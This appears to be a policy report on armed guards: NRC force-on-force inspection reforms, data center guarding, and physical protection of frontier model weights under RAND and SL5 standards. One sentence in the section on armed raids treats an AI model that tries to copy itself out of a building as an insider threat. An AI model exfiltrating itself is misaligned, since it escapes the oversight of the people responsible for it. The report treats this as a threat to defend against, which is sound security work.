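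Each inspection once included three NRC-run exercises, then two, and from January 2026 only one, with inspectors also observing an exercise that the owner ran. In February 2026, the NRC's staff proposed going back to two NRC exercises, in a single visit, and dropping the separate observation. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) explains that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one kind of attack. The staff also proposed letting owners write the scenarios and abolishing the labels.

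In their written decision of April 2, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners accepted the last two changes but kept a single exercise. They also went further than the staff had suggested, deciding that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises and observe one that the owner conducts. The staff must describe a plan for the change by June 2028, and must also work with the industry on moving away from laser gear and attack teams that the NRC provides. If plants' performance declines significantly, the agency is to adjust its oversight promptly.

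#### The industry's case

In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute had recommended ending NRC-led exercises, letting owners run them and concentrating on credible threats. It presented these changes as part of a wider reform of the agency. A presidential order that May had told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. Some companies objected even to the staff's return to two exercises, which they saw as an increase in oversight.

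The NRC's staff estimated that a typical force-on-force inspection takes 393 hours of direct work per plant every three years, and that the new format would take 144 hours if the owner wrote the scenarios and 208 if the NRC did. At roughly $300 an hour, about what the NRC charges for inspectors' time, saving 200 hours would be worth $60,000 per plant every three years. That is less than half the yearly cost of one guard at $150,000. The owner probably spends much more on a second guard force and weeks of preparation, and it would still have most of those costs if it ran the exercise itself.

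The better arguments are about what plants learn. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, said of the owners, "They know their facilities better than we do", and argued that involving them would make scenarios more realistic. He also thought that removing the labels would end a win-or-lose attitude and help both sides learn. That is plausible, because a guard supervisor who expects a penalty has a reason to blame the controllers instead of admitting a mistake, and the staff reported that the labels had led to disputes over scenario planning.

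The drawback is that outsiders lose the only public measure of how often guards fail. The NRC must still send Congress a yearly report on the results of each evaluation, but without labels the report can no longer count losses in the same way. The agency could have stopped penalizing owners for losing and still published the number of losses.

#### The conflict of interest

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman comparing the future exercises to professional wrestling. He argues that letting plant managers run their own test creates an unacceptable conflict of interest and violates the law. The law's wording gives the NRC's position some support. Section 170D requires the agency to conduct the evaluation, and inspectors who watch and judge an owner's exercise could be doing that. The law also lets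 the commissioners decide how much protection against conflicts is necessary. NRC lawyers did not object to the staff's paper, but that paper proposed keeping NRC-run exercises.

The staff's background paper supports Lyman more strongly than the law does. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: a mock attack team independent of the plant, standard laser gear, and scenarios the NRC develops with little input from the owner. It notes that none of them applies when the NRC observes an owner's exercise. Unless the 2028 plan replaces these safeguards, the commissioners' decision makes permanent a kind of exercise that lacks the protections the agency has relied on. The existing safeguards were imperfect too, since the trade association that wanted to end NRC-led exercises manages one of the attack teams.

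The owner's incentives are the main problem. An owner whose guards win an exercise easily gains little by making the next one harder, because a harder one might reveal a weakness that costs millions of dollars to fix. An honest owner may do so anyway, but the observers need a way to recognize one that doesn't. They could at least choose the target, the date and the shift, bring attackers from another company and inspect the laser gear.

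The promise to respond to declining performance will also be hard to keep. At one exercise per inspection, the NRC would see about 18 a year. If guards lost 3 percent of exercises, 58 percent of years would have no losses. If they lost 6 percent, 33 percent of years would still have none. The failure rate could therefore double without anyone noticing for a long time, even if inspectors recorded every loss.

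### The rules in force now

The NRC continues to run exercises for now. The NRC (2026) issued a new force-on-force procedure on June 5, and its *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in effect since July 1, still requires a force-on-force inspection of each plant every three years. The program allows about 180 hours per inspection, or 60 a year. All routine security inspections together now take about 161 hours a year at each plant, down from 287.

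Until 2028, the NRC runs one exercise at each plant per cycle and inspects another that the owner runs. The owner may write the scenario for the NRC's exercise, but the NRC picks the target, the direction of attack and which features of the design basis threat to include, and must approve the finished scenario. The owner records weaknesses in its system for tracking and fixing problems, which inspectors check by sampling.

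The staff also planned to limit how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, using a scoring system like DOE's that the industry would develop. This could prevent elaborate scenarios that no real attacker would attempt. But the plant must be able to defeat the whole threat, and an exercise that includes only part of it may not show whether the plant can.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), which explains the April vote to the public, describes the owners' larger role in planning but does not mention that the agency will stop running the exercises after 2028.

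### What makes a test informative

An exercise shows far more than who won. If the guards win ten exercises out of ten, the site can conclude only that their true failure rate is probably below about 26 percent. Ten timed responses, if they vary as much as in the worked case, would give the average response time to within about 50 seconds. A site should record when each alarm sounded, when someone judged it correctly, whether the message got through and when each responder was in position. It can use these figures in the effectiveness calculation and retest each one on ordinary days without staging an attack.

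The exercise also has to be hard enough that guards sometimes lose. A force that always beats six attackers may lose to seven, or may be able to beat ten, and the owner can't tell which. Raising the difficulty until the guards fail would show how much margin they have. These exercises should carry no penalty for losing, because an owner penalized for every loss will prefer easy exercises.

Some tests should come without warning. A full mock attack must be announced for safety reasons, but a supervisor can call out the responders at three in the morning, with no weapons in use, and time them. For a mock attack, the organizers can tell every shift that it may take part and draw one at random shortly before the start, so that the owner can't fill the exercise with its best officers. They can also compare the number of guards in the exercise with the normal roster.

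When guards lose a mock attack, a second exercise should test the same weakness in a different scenario, because guards who have rehearsed one attack may have learned only how to beat that one. The judges of the second exercise should have no stake in the result, and someone outside the site should keep count of the losses.

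## Contract guards at commercial data centers

Most commercial data centers have no armed guards, so few could hold a mock attack like those at nuclear plants. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government found that owners still decided what protection to have, and that the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new requirements for data centers.

### The job

The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, surveyed about 50 member organizations in 2017. *Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019) reported that 94 percent of those who answered had guards around the clock. Heslin and Lawrence also interviewed seven operators in North America, Europe and Asia, who described what their guards do all day.

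A technician who comes to repair a server usually stops first at a gate, where a guard checks that the visit was scheduled. At the front desk, another guard takes the technician's government identification and work ticket and issues a badge for the day. Many sites then require someone to escort the technician to the right rack and stay there. Other guards patrol the grounds, watch the cameras and respond to alarms. At small sites, two people do all of this.

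One company with four data centers in Europe generally kept two guards on duty at each. Staffing two posts around the clock takes about ten employees. A North American site had more guards during business hours and rotated them every two hours to keep them alert.

One of the seven operators had armed guards at some sites, but armed guards are rare, especially outside the United States. Guards generally have instructions to call the police if a conflict seems likely. Operators rarely publish post orders, the written instructions for each guard position, but those interviewed described similar ones. Guards could stop misconduct and eject rule-breakers, but they left armed intruders to the police.

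The security company that supplies the guards generally checks their backgrounds, often with the operator's oversight or approval, and the operator trains them in its own procedures. Some operators prefer to hire guards themselves. The data center company RagingWire employed all its own guards, and its security director told Security Magazine in 2019 (*Securing a World-Class Data Center*) that he looked for people with military or police experience. He also expected guards to tidy up and deal with plumbing, parking and wildlife.

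### Pay, turnover and licensing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 1,283,470 security guards in the United States in May 2025, with a median wage of $18.28 an hour and mean annual pay of $42,470. These figures cover every kind of guard, including those in shops and hospitals, so data center guards may earn more. But Heslin and Lawrence noted that guards are often among the lowest-paid people in a data center. By comparison, the top rate for mobile combat officers in 2008 was at least $22.64 an hour at each of DOE's six main sites, or about $34 in 2025 prices.

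About 59 percent of guards work for guard companies and similar businesses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*. The bureau projects about 162,300 openings a year through 2034 but almost no growth in the number of jobs. Most of the openings will come from people leaving the occupation, at roughly 13 percent a year. Turnover at any one site must be higher, because that rate leaves out guards who move to another guard company or another building.

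Other estimates are less reliable. Truest's *Security Services & Guards Careers*, a page for job seekers, gives a government quit rate of 25 percent a year, but that rate covers the whole administrative services sector, including cleaners and temporary office staff. Companies that sell hiring and scheduling software to guard firms often quote turnover of 100 percent or more, and a high number helps them sell it. At a site with ten guards, turnover of 13 percent would mean replacing one or two people a year, while 100 percent would mean replacing all ten. A customer can ask for the turnover at its own site, which matters more than any national estimate.

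State licensing rules vary widely:

- **California** requires a license, with a fingerprint check against state and FBI records. Guards need eight hours of training before their first shift, 40 hours in total within six months, and eight more each year.
- **Virginia**, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, also checks fingerprints and requires 18 hours of training for unarmed guards.
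- **Wyoming** has no state license for guards and leaves the matter to its cities.

Even California's 40 hours amount to only one working week. Most states are stricter about armed guards, who need firearms training and usually a more thorough background check. Most of the seven operators Heslin and Lawrence interviewed went beyond the state minimum by requiring a new background check every year, and one also required yearly drug tests.

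### What customers and auditors check

A company that rents space in a data center can't easily judge the guards itself, so it often relies on an auditor's report. Two common standards are SOC 2, which the American accounting profession developed for companies that handle other people's data, and ISO 27001, which is international and covers managing information security. RagingWire underwent both kinds of audit, along with others for payment cards, health records and federal systems.

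Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires guards. SOC 2 requires a company to let only authorized people into places such as data centers. ISO 27001's controls include secure perimeters, entry controls and continuous monitoring for intruders, but cameras and alarms can do the monitoring. The US government's catalog of controls for federal computer systems lets a site control its entrances with either access devices or guards.

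If a company lists guards among its safeguards, the auditor checks whether they follow the company's procedures. A "Type 2" SOC report covers several months, so the auditor might compare a sample of visitor records with the rule that every visitor must have an escort. If guards skip the escort for one visitor in 20 and record that they did, a sample of 25 visits has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of these visits. But if a guard lets someone in without recording the visit, the sample can't include it. Neither standard sets a number of attackers that guards must be prepared for or requires a test of whether they could stop an armed group.

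The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Physical Security of Data Centres Standard* (2024), which covers academic computing facilities, is more specific about response. It requires someone to monitor alarms at all hours and to respond to an intrusion in less than 60 minutes, but it doesn't require guards on site. If responders took the full hour, thieves who needed only minutes would usually be gone.

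Customers can demand more than auditors do. Heslin and Lawrence found that some customers put strict security requirements in their requests for bids, and that one operator's contract with its guard company included performance measures. A few companies had hired testers to try to get past their checks. Sometimes a department other than IT arranged the test, which made the testers harder to recognize. These tests resemble a real intrusion more closely than a records review does, but they show only whether someone could get in by deception, not by force.

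### Industry advice on guards

The Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, published *Data Center Security Principles* in 2026. Its 12 principles include overlapping layers of protection and giving people only the access they need, but none mentions guards. One principle is to base spending on a formal risk assessment. Another is that when two measures protect equally well and cost the same, the one that interferes less with operations is better. An owner could use these principles to justify either an armed force or no guards. The association plans more detailed guidance.

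*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton 2025), another report from the association, says a main reason operators adopt new technology is to rely less on on-site guards. Some users told Dunton that AI analysis of camera footage had cut nuisance alarms by as much as 90 percent. The association's members sell such equipment, so independent tests would be better evidence. Relying less on on-site guards is reasonable at posts where a guard only watches and calls the police, because someone at a remote screen can do both. But a remote operator can't escort a technician or notice that a visitor has gone to the wrong rack.

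Dunton also reported that physical security often gets 5 percent or less of the budget for a new data center, and sometimes less than 1 percent. Builders then have to add missing equipment, and the owner relies on temporary measures, such as extra guards, until that equipment works.

### The Chicago robbery

On October 2, 2007, robbers attacked a Chicago data center belonging to C I Host, which rented out space for customers' servers, and overpowered an IT worker on the night shift. The company's chief executive, Christopher Faulkner, said a guard from a security company was not at his post, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*. Police said no guards were there, according to *Insecure Servers* (Miner, 2007) in the *Chicago Reader*.

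Accounts of the robbery differ. Faulkner said that two masked men climbed a fire escape, waited in a hallway for the worker and pistol-whipped him. They used his badge and code, forced him to scan his finger, and held him for two hours. In a letter to customers, which Data Center Knowledge reproduced in part, the company said that the intruders cut through a wall with a power saw and used a Taser on the worker. Miner said the worker had come in response to the burglar alarm. Police valued the stolen equipment at $15,000, while Faulkner estimated that new replacements would cost $50,000 to $100,000. It was the fourth theft at the site in just over two years.

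The badge, code and fingerprint checks could not keep the robbers out once they had the worker who could pass all three. If they did hold him for two hours, police who took 15 minutes to arrive would have had ample time, so a second, unarmed person watching the cameras from elsewhere could have made a large difference. The guards who did work there were not thorough. When Miner visited with a customer, the guard checked the customer's identification, ignored Miner, let both into the server room and left.

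After the robbery, Faulkner dropped the security company and hired an armed guard directly, so that his own company could "control more of what he does". He doubted that an armed guard would have stopped the robbery, and he trained his staff to cooperate fully with intruders. That training is sensible for protecting staff, and the law rarely allows a guard to shoot someone to protect a server.

Price partly explains the weak protection. One customer paid C I Host $3,800 a year and thought a competitor with more guards and locked doors would charge two to four times as much. C I Host's lawyer said that customers had come for cheap service and that the company had no money to compensate them.

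### Recent thefts and threats

After the Chicago robbery, the president of AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, thought such robberies were unlikely to become a trend. He appears to have been right about occupied buildings, but thieves have since targeted the trucks that supply them. An NBC investigation put losses in transit at more than $100 million since June 2026, according to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026). In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a large data center campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer was found days later without its $13 million of equipment. Guards at the destination could not have prevented the theft. Separately, police near Chicago recovered about $300,000 of copper wire from a trailer in a truck yard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves target AI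 data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*.

People have also threatened the buildings' staff. On November 18, 2026, police learned that someone had found a note threatening a shooting at the QTS data center in Fayetteville. WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) reported that officers searched the campus while managers evacuated part of it, and that the officers then judged it secure. This is how the commercial model should work, but in this case there was a warning. If a gunman arrived without one, unarmed guards would have to lock doors, direct people to safety and wait for the police. Only some of the operators in the Uptime interviews trained for this, and others thought they didn't need to.

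In AFCOM's 2026 survey, more than half of data center professionals named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, Bloomberg Government reported. That category included both insiders and outsiders, so the result doesn't show how many respondents feared an armed raid. A senior executive at Salute, which supplies guards and other services to data centers, reported a surge in inquiries about security. Salute benefits from such concern, but the inquiries came soon after the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March, which gave customers a good reason to ask.

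### Data center guards and nuclear guards compared

| | Typical commercial data center | US nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Trespassers, thieves and people who break site rules, as the owner judges | A threat the government defines, including trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives and inside help |
| Arms | Usually none | Handguns, rifles and shotguns, with heavier weapons at some sites |
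| Vetting | Criminal record check, which some operators repeat yearly | Background investigation, psychological assessment and random drug tests, plus a Q clearance for guards of DOE's Category I material |
| Training | State minimum, which may be zero, plus the site's procedures | Nine to 16 weeks of basic training at DOE sites in 2008; yearly firearms courses and quarterly drills at power plants |
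| Testing | Audits of records and, at some sites, hired intruders | Mock attacks and repeated firearms and fitness tests |
| Response to armed attackers | Call the police and protect people | Fight |

### Why the lighter model has been reasonable

Data center break-ins have been rare, and most have cost little compared with an armed force. The 50 or so organizations in Uptime's 2017 survey reported ten attempts to enter their sites over five years, plus two successful intrusions. That is about one successful intrusion per organization every 125 years. Some incidents are harmless, as when local residents climbed one operator's fence to take a shortcut.

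Ten armed responders on duty at all hours would cost about $7.7 million a year at $150,000 an officer. Even if they stopped every intrusion, the average intrusion would have to cost about $960 million for them to pay for themselves. The survey is small, so the true intrusion rate could be three times as high, but the average loss would still have to exceed $300 million. The servers stolen in Chicago were worth less than a thousandth of that, and an owner can insure such equipment and keep copies of its data elsewhere.

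Ordinary guards also prevent losses that are more common than those from attacks. Uptime found that human error caused more than 60 percent of data center outages. The incident reports it collected over nearly 20 years included no outages caused by malicious action. An unarmed guard who stops a technician from shutting down the wrong equipment may therefore save an operator more than an armed one would. Britain's National Protective Security Authority judged in *Data Centre Security* that attacks to disrupt a data center were less likely than attempts to acquire or degrade its data, though it warned that the effects of losing the service could spread widely.

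These figures come from before the AI boom, when few buildings held billions of dollars of equipment. They also cover only what an intrusion costs the owner, not harm to customers and the public. An operator whose building is worth far more to attackers than those in the 2017 survey should make its own estimate, especially if it could lose something that insurance and backup copies can't restore, such as the secrecy of a frontier model's weights.

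## Guarding facilities that hold frontier model weights

Most published guidance on protecting model weights from armed or stealthy intruders comes from RAND and a nonprofit task force that builds on its work. Neither specifies how many armed attackers guards should be able to defeat.

### RAND's guard requirements

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the five security levels and listed physical protections for each. The table shows what each level adds.

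| Level | Main physical protections |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The main copies of the weights sit in ordinary cloud data centers, which have guards |
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorized people and log visitors, and weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, with searches for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month |
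| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route at all times, so that no one person or pair can get in without further approval, and no phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby |
| SL5 | Multiple armed guards at all times, nobody working alone, and roughly weekly inspections of equipment for bugs, drill holes and swapped cables |

A company can meet the SL1 and SL2 requirements for data centers by renting space from a standard cloud provider. At SL3, the AI company or a high-end security firm must run physical security, rather than the building's owner. At SL4, two insiders who conspired to get around a two-person rule would still need someone else's approval.

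RAND calls for armed guards only at SL5, and it asks for "multiple" guards without specifying a number, weapons or response time. Two officers with pistols would meet that requirement, as would a force like the one at a nuclear weapons plant. RAND also calls for tests of physical security from SL3 upward, and at SL4 the testers must have experience with capable foreign intelligence services. These tests can show whether someone can sneak past the guards, but not whether the guards would win a fight.

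### RAND's estimates for armed attacks

RAND also asked its experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with each of the 38 ways to steal weights. The table shows the scores for three of them as the percentages RAND assigned to each score.

| Attacker | Budget for the operation | Armed break-in | Military takeover | Bribing or recruiting an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
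| Professional hackers | Up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Leading states, standard operations | Up to $10 million | 20–40% | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Leading states, top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | 60–80% | 20–40% | Over 80% |

These figures are for an average technology company with SL1 security, so they don't predict what would happen at a site with armed guards. They also depend on whether the attacker would be willing to try. RAND thinks a state's soldiers would find it fairly easy to seize a data center, so the low score for a military takeover probably reflects the likely retaliation. The experts disagreed widely about physical attacks, and the scores are a rough average of their opinions.

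The estimates rest on little evidence. RAND's only example of an armed break-in is the 2007 Chicago robbery, in which thieves took ordinary servers. RAND writes that the thieves incapacitated a guard, but the police said no guards were there.

The main example of a military takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar. According to RAND, on the day of the coup the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. The army was taking over its own country, so there was no foreign government to retaliate and no police force to call. RAND based its estimates mostly on a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on its soil.

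### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI companies, government security specialists and data center operators, wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, published in March. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom chips.

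The draft adapts US intelligence agencies' rules for building rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding must keep radio signals from escaping. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Inside these rooms, the machines that work directly on the weights form a "Weight Enclave" with its own tighter controls.

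The draft also borrows two limits on alarm response time, five minutes for protected material out in the open and 15 minutes for material locked in an approved container while the room is empty. A server can't run inside a safe, so the five-minute limit probably applies to it. In the worked case, where attackers need six more minutes after the alarm, the probability of interrupting them is 0.57 with a five-minute response and 0.03 with a 15-minute response. A site could meet either limit and still fail to stop a fast raid, so the designers would have to choose walls and doors to match the response time.

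At least two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by level of access, and only the top tier may enter without an escort. Applicants fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. Investigators interview references for the top two tiers, and the company repeats the checks every 13 months for the top tier. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and ask whether SL5 will need government help.

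The company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the standard. That creates the same conflict of interest as a reactor owner judging a mock attack on its own plant, because the signer works for the company that would pay for any repairs. The draft lists as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance.

The draft's physical-security sections don't specify how many guards a site needs or whether they should be armed, and don't require mock attacks. The draft is deliberately incomplete, so later versions could cover these points. Guards also take a long time to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says companies should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, but DOE recommends taking at least a year, when possible, to prepare a replacement guard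 force. An AI company would therefore need trained officers, or a firm contract for them, before deciding to activate SL5.

The access rules also affect how a site should use its guards. A force with ten armed posts employs about 52 officers, who would all need top-tier vetting if each had to be able to enter the enclave alone. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, which the guards alone would exceed. It is better to station the officers outside without keys and have the alarm station unlock the door in an emergency.

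Some designs would need fewer people inside. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings that only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, but it now says such buildings are possible with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

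### What a thief needs to take

Recapture can't be the backup plan against theft of model weights. It works at a nuclear site because guards who retake the vault get the material back, but retaking a server room does not undo the theft if a copy has already left the site. Police may still need to enter to free hostages or stop sabotage.

Containment works only against a thief who has to carry something out, such as a drive, so technical limits have to stop data from leaving through a cable. At SL4, RAND calls for cables or other hardware that limit the total data leaving the protected area, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leak. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be enough for a thief, and suggests assuming that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. A tenth would take two years to leak, which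 leaves time to notice the theft.

If the weights are encrypted, a thief with a copy needs only the key to read it, and a 256-bit key fits on a scrap of paper as 64 characters. Exit searches can't reliably find that, and a person could instead photograph the key or read it over the phone. RAND also warns that attackers can sometimes recover keys from the electrical or radio signals that equipment gives off. Its solution for SL5 is special hardware that runs the model but cannot output the weights.

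The right response strategy therefore depends on what the guards are protecting:

| Item | Strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A key that people can read | Denial of access | Someone who has seen it can pass it on |
| A machine running the model | Denial of access, or denial of task if getting the weights out takes long enough | The weights sit unencrypted in its memory |
| A drive with encrypted weights | Containment | It is useless without the key, and a thief has to carry it out |
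| Power and cooling equipment | Denial of task | The harm comes from destroying it, not from reaching it |

### Erasing the keys on alarm

A site can also destroy its decryption keys before attackers reach them. If the machines clear their memory at the same time, the attackers would find only encrypted data. This can replace containment because they would have nothing useful to carry away.

In the worked case, guards with a four-minute response stopped 56 percent of attacks. Suppose the site instead erases its keys one minute after the alarm, and the alarm and message are as likely to get through as before. The attackers need six minutes, so erasure comes in time after almost every alarm. It prevents about 85 percent of thefts, whether there are two attackers or 20, because it doesn't depend on guards winning a fight.

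RAND's SL5 benchmark has a related rule that lost keys must be unrecoverable. The rule is meant to deny attackers a second route to the weights, but it also means that a site that erased its keys could never read its copy again. To keep the weights, the company would need another protected and guarded site with its own copy and keys.

A site with ten false alarms a day can't erase its keys each time, so an operator should first check the alarm, or two independent sensors should agree. If mistaken erasures happened once a year and recovery took a day, the site would lose about 0.3 percent of its running time. Erasing the keys makes theft harder, but an attacker who wanted only to interrupt the service could set off the erasure on purpose.

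Erasure also depends on an alarm. If an insider cuts the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.1, as in the earlier example, erasure prevents only about 9 percent of thefts. It also doesn't help if a thief has already copied both the weights and the key. The site should practice erasure with dummy keys and time it, which is much easier than staging a mock attack.

### Sabotage and the area to guard

A company that worries only about theft can concentrate its guards around one room, but if it also worries about sabotage, it has to protect the substations, cooling plant and cables that keep the machines running. A room 30 meters on a side has a perimeter of 120 meters, while a campus one kilometer on a side has a perimeter of four kilometers, more than 30 times as long.

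Thiergart and colleagues base their choice of which intelligence agency building rules apply on the threat. Protecting against theft of weights and keys requires one set of rules, and protecting against sabotage as well requires more. The draft leaves open whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building. Its size matters a great deal for guarding, because the draft puts training inside the enclave along with everything else that uses the weights directly. A few officers might protect a room where a company stores a finished model, but training a frontier model can take up a whole data center.

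Owners can accept some of the sabotage risk. If a second site can take over the work, an owner whose first site is wrecked loses money and time but no secrets. Guards could then concentrate on the weights, and the owner could insure the rest.

### Three sizes of force

A small facility that holds model weights might be a windowless room with a few racks inside a larger data center. The data center already has unarmed guards, cameras and a staffed alarm station. The owner is choosing between two, four and ten armed posts, staffed around the clock.

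A simple model of a gunfight can compare them. Suppose everyone on both sides shoots equally well, and the chance that the next casualty is an attacker equals the guards' share of the people still fighting. With four guards against two attackers, that chance is four in six. Repeating the step until one side has nobody left gives the guards' chance of winning:

| Armed posts | Officers employed | Cost a year | Against two attackers | Against four | Against six |
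|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | $1.5 million | 0.50 | 0.08 | Below 0.01 |
| Four | 21 | $3.1 million | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Ten | 52 | $7.7 million | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.96 |

The costs are based on $150,000 per officer. The model leaves out cover, surprise and differences in weapons, and it assumes that every officer reaches the fight. If only six of the ten do, their chance of beating six attackers falls from 0.96 to 0.50.

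Each force also needs enough delay after the alarm to reach the attackers. If barriers hold attackers for twice the response time, the earlier formula gives a probability of interruption of about 0.80.

Two officers on post can stop a lone intruder, back up the searches at the door and keep a dismissed employee out. They shouldn't expect to defeat an armed team, so their job in such an attack is to confirm it, trigger the key erasure and stay alive until the police come. If the police need 15 minutes, the barriers would have to hold for 30 minutes to protect the equipment. If the only aim is to protect the weights and erasure takes one minute, two minutes of delay is enough.

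Four officers on post could handle two armed robbers, but would have only an even chance against four. If the officers can be in position within two minutes, the barriers need to hold for four minutes. The site would then stop about 74 percent of attacks by two people (0.80 × 0.92), even without erasure. One officer could also search a visitor while another watches, leaving two in reserve.

**Ten posts** match the NRC's current minimum number of armed responders at a reactor. This force could take on six trained attackers if all ten officers reached their positions. If reaching their positions takes three minutes, the barriers need to hold for six minutes, and the site would then stop about 77 percent of such attacks. This is the only one of the three forces that could spare officers to defend power and cooling equipment, but they would then be unavailable to defend the enclosure.

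If a site only needs to protect its weights, four guard posts with key erasure look like the best value. Erasing the keys protects the weights from a large team, while the officers handle the smaller, more likely intrusions. Without key erasure, an owner that expects a trained team needs closer to ten posts. Ten posts also make sense if a government asks the site to withstand sabotage, though a larger force includes more potential insiders.

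### Government land and federal rules

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The first three had large guard forces in 2008. A company that leased land there would have trained, armed officers nearby, so it might seem to get the ten-post option for free.

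How much protection Savannah River's officers would give a data center there depends on the lease. The site covers 310 square miles, so the nearest officers could be ten miles away. At 60 miles an hour they would need ten minutes to arrive, which gives a 0.11 probability of interrupting attackers who need six minutes. Their first duty is to protect nuclear material, and an attack on the data center could be meant to draw them away from it. The lease would have to assign officers to the data center, specify who pays them, and keep them there during alarms elsewhere on the site.

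Putting a data center on federal land doesn't automatically give guards the legal power to protect model weights. DOE's guards can make arrests for crimes involving federal property, but a private tenant's servers might not count as federal property. If the government owned the servers, the arrest powers would be clearer, but Congress or DOE would still have to extend the deadly-force rule to cover data.

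Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. A purchasing rule like this can be strict because companies that dislike it can decline to sell, but it doesn't apply to developers that don't want military contracts.

Other efforts are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, studies threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that the government name AI data centers as the 17th critical infrastructure sector and set minimum standards for their physical security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center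 Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified work.

RAND notes that competitive pressure makes it doubtful that companies will regulate themselves adequately, but that overly strict requirements could limit innovation. A fixed minimum of ten armed posts would be a small expense for the largest AI companies but a serious one for a new competitor. A rule that specifies the threat to defend against and lets companies choose between guards, barriers and erasure would be fairer, provided an independent party tests the defenses.

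### Is an armed raid the wrong thing to worry about?

A spy agency that can bribe an engineer or break in over the network has little reason to send gunmen. RAND estimates that, in standard operations by leading states, an armed break-in has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, while exploiting a newly found software flaw or finding a poorly protected extra copy of the weights has a chance above 80 percent. Distillation doesn't require the weights, and Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts to carry it out.

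The objection is right about the order of spending. RAND itself recommends completing each security level before investing heavily in the next, and it leaves armed guards until SL5. A company whose engineers can still copy weights to a laptop should fix that before it hires armed guards.

Guards remain useful as a company closes its network routes, because the remaining physical routes become more attractive to attackers. Guards also provide much of the protection against insiders by enforcing the ban on devices, checking that two people are present and searching whoever leaves. Most of these tasks don't require a gun. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider. Guards can't see what a model does, but they can keep a person with a USB stick from helping it.

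### Cost

Cost is a weak objection to posting armed guards at a single site. Ten armed posts would cost $7.7 million a year, while Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could pass a trillion dollars by 2027.

The objection is stronger when a company serves customers from many places. If it ran the model in 20 data centers, ten posts at each would take about 1,030 officers and cost $155 million a year. Hiring and vetting that many officers would be harder than paying them. DOE faced the same problem with nuclear material and reduced the number of places it had to defend. An AI company can keep readable weights at one or two sites and equip the others with tamper-resistant machines that hold the weights but can't output them. RAND thinks such machines are the right approach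 for SL5, but in 2024 it knew of none that existed. It also asked for a protective casing that meets level 6 of a federal standard, but the standard has only four levels, so a builder would have to agree on the specification with a security agency.

Strict security may hurt a company more by disrupting daily work than by adding the expense of guards. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would slow research and collaboration. Researchers who can't bring in a phone, work alone or try out code freely will get less done, and their company may fall behind a rival with looser security.

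### Limited authority

Private guards generally can't legally shoot an unarmed thief to save a drive, but a site can prepare for this by planning to lock the exits and erase the keys needed to decrypt the drive. If attackers threaten people with guns, guards have a right to defend themselves and others, even in states that don't allow deadly force to protect property.

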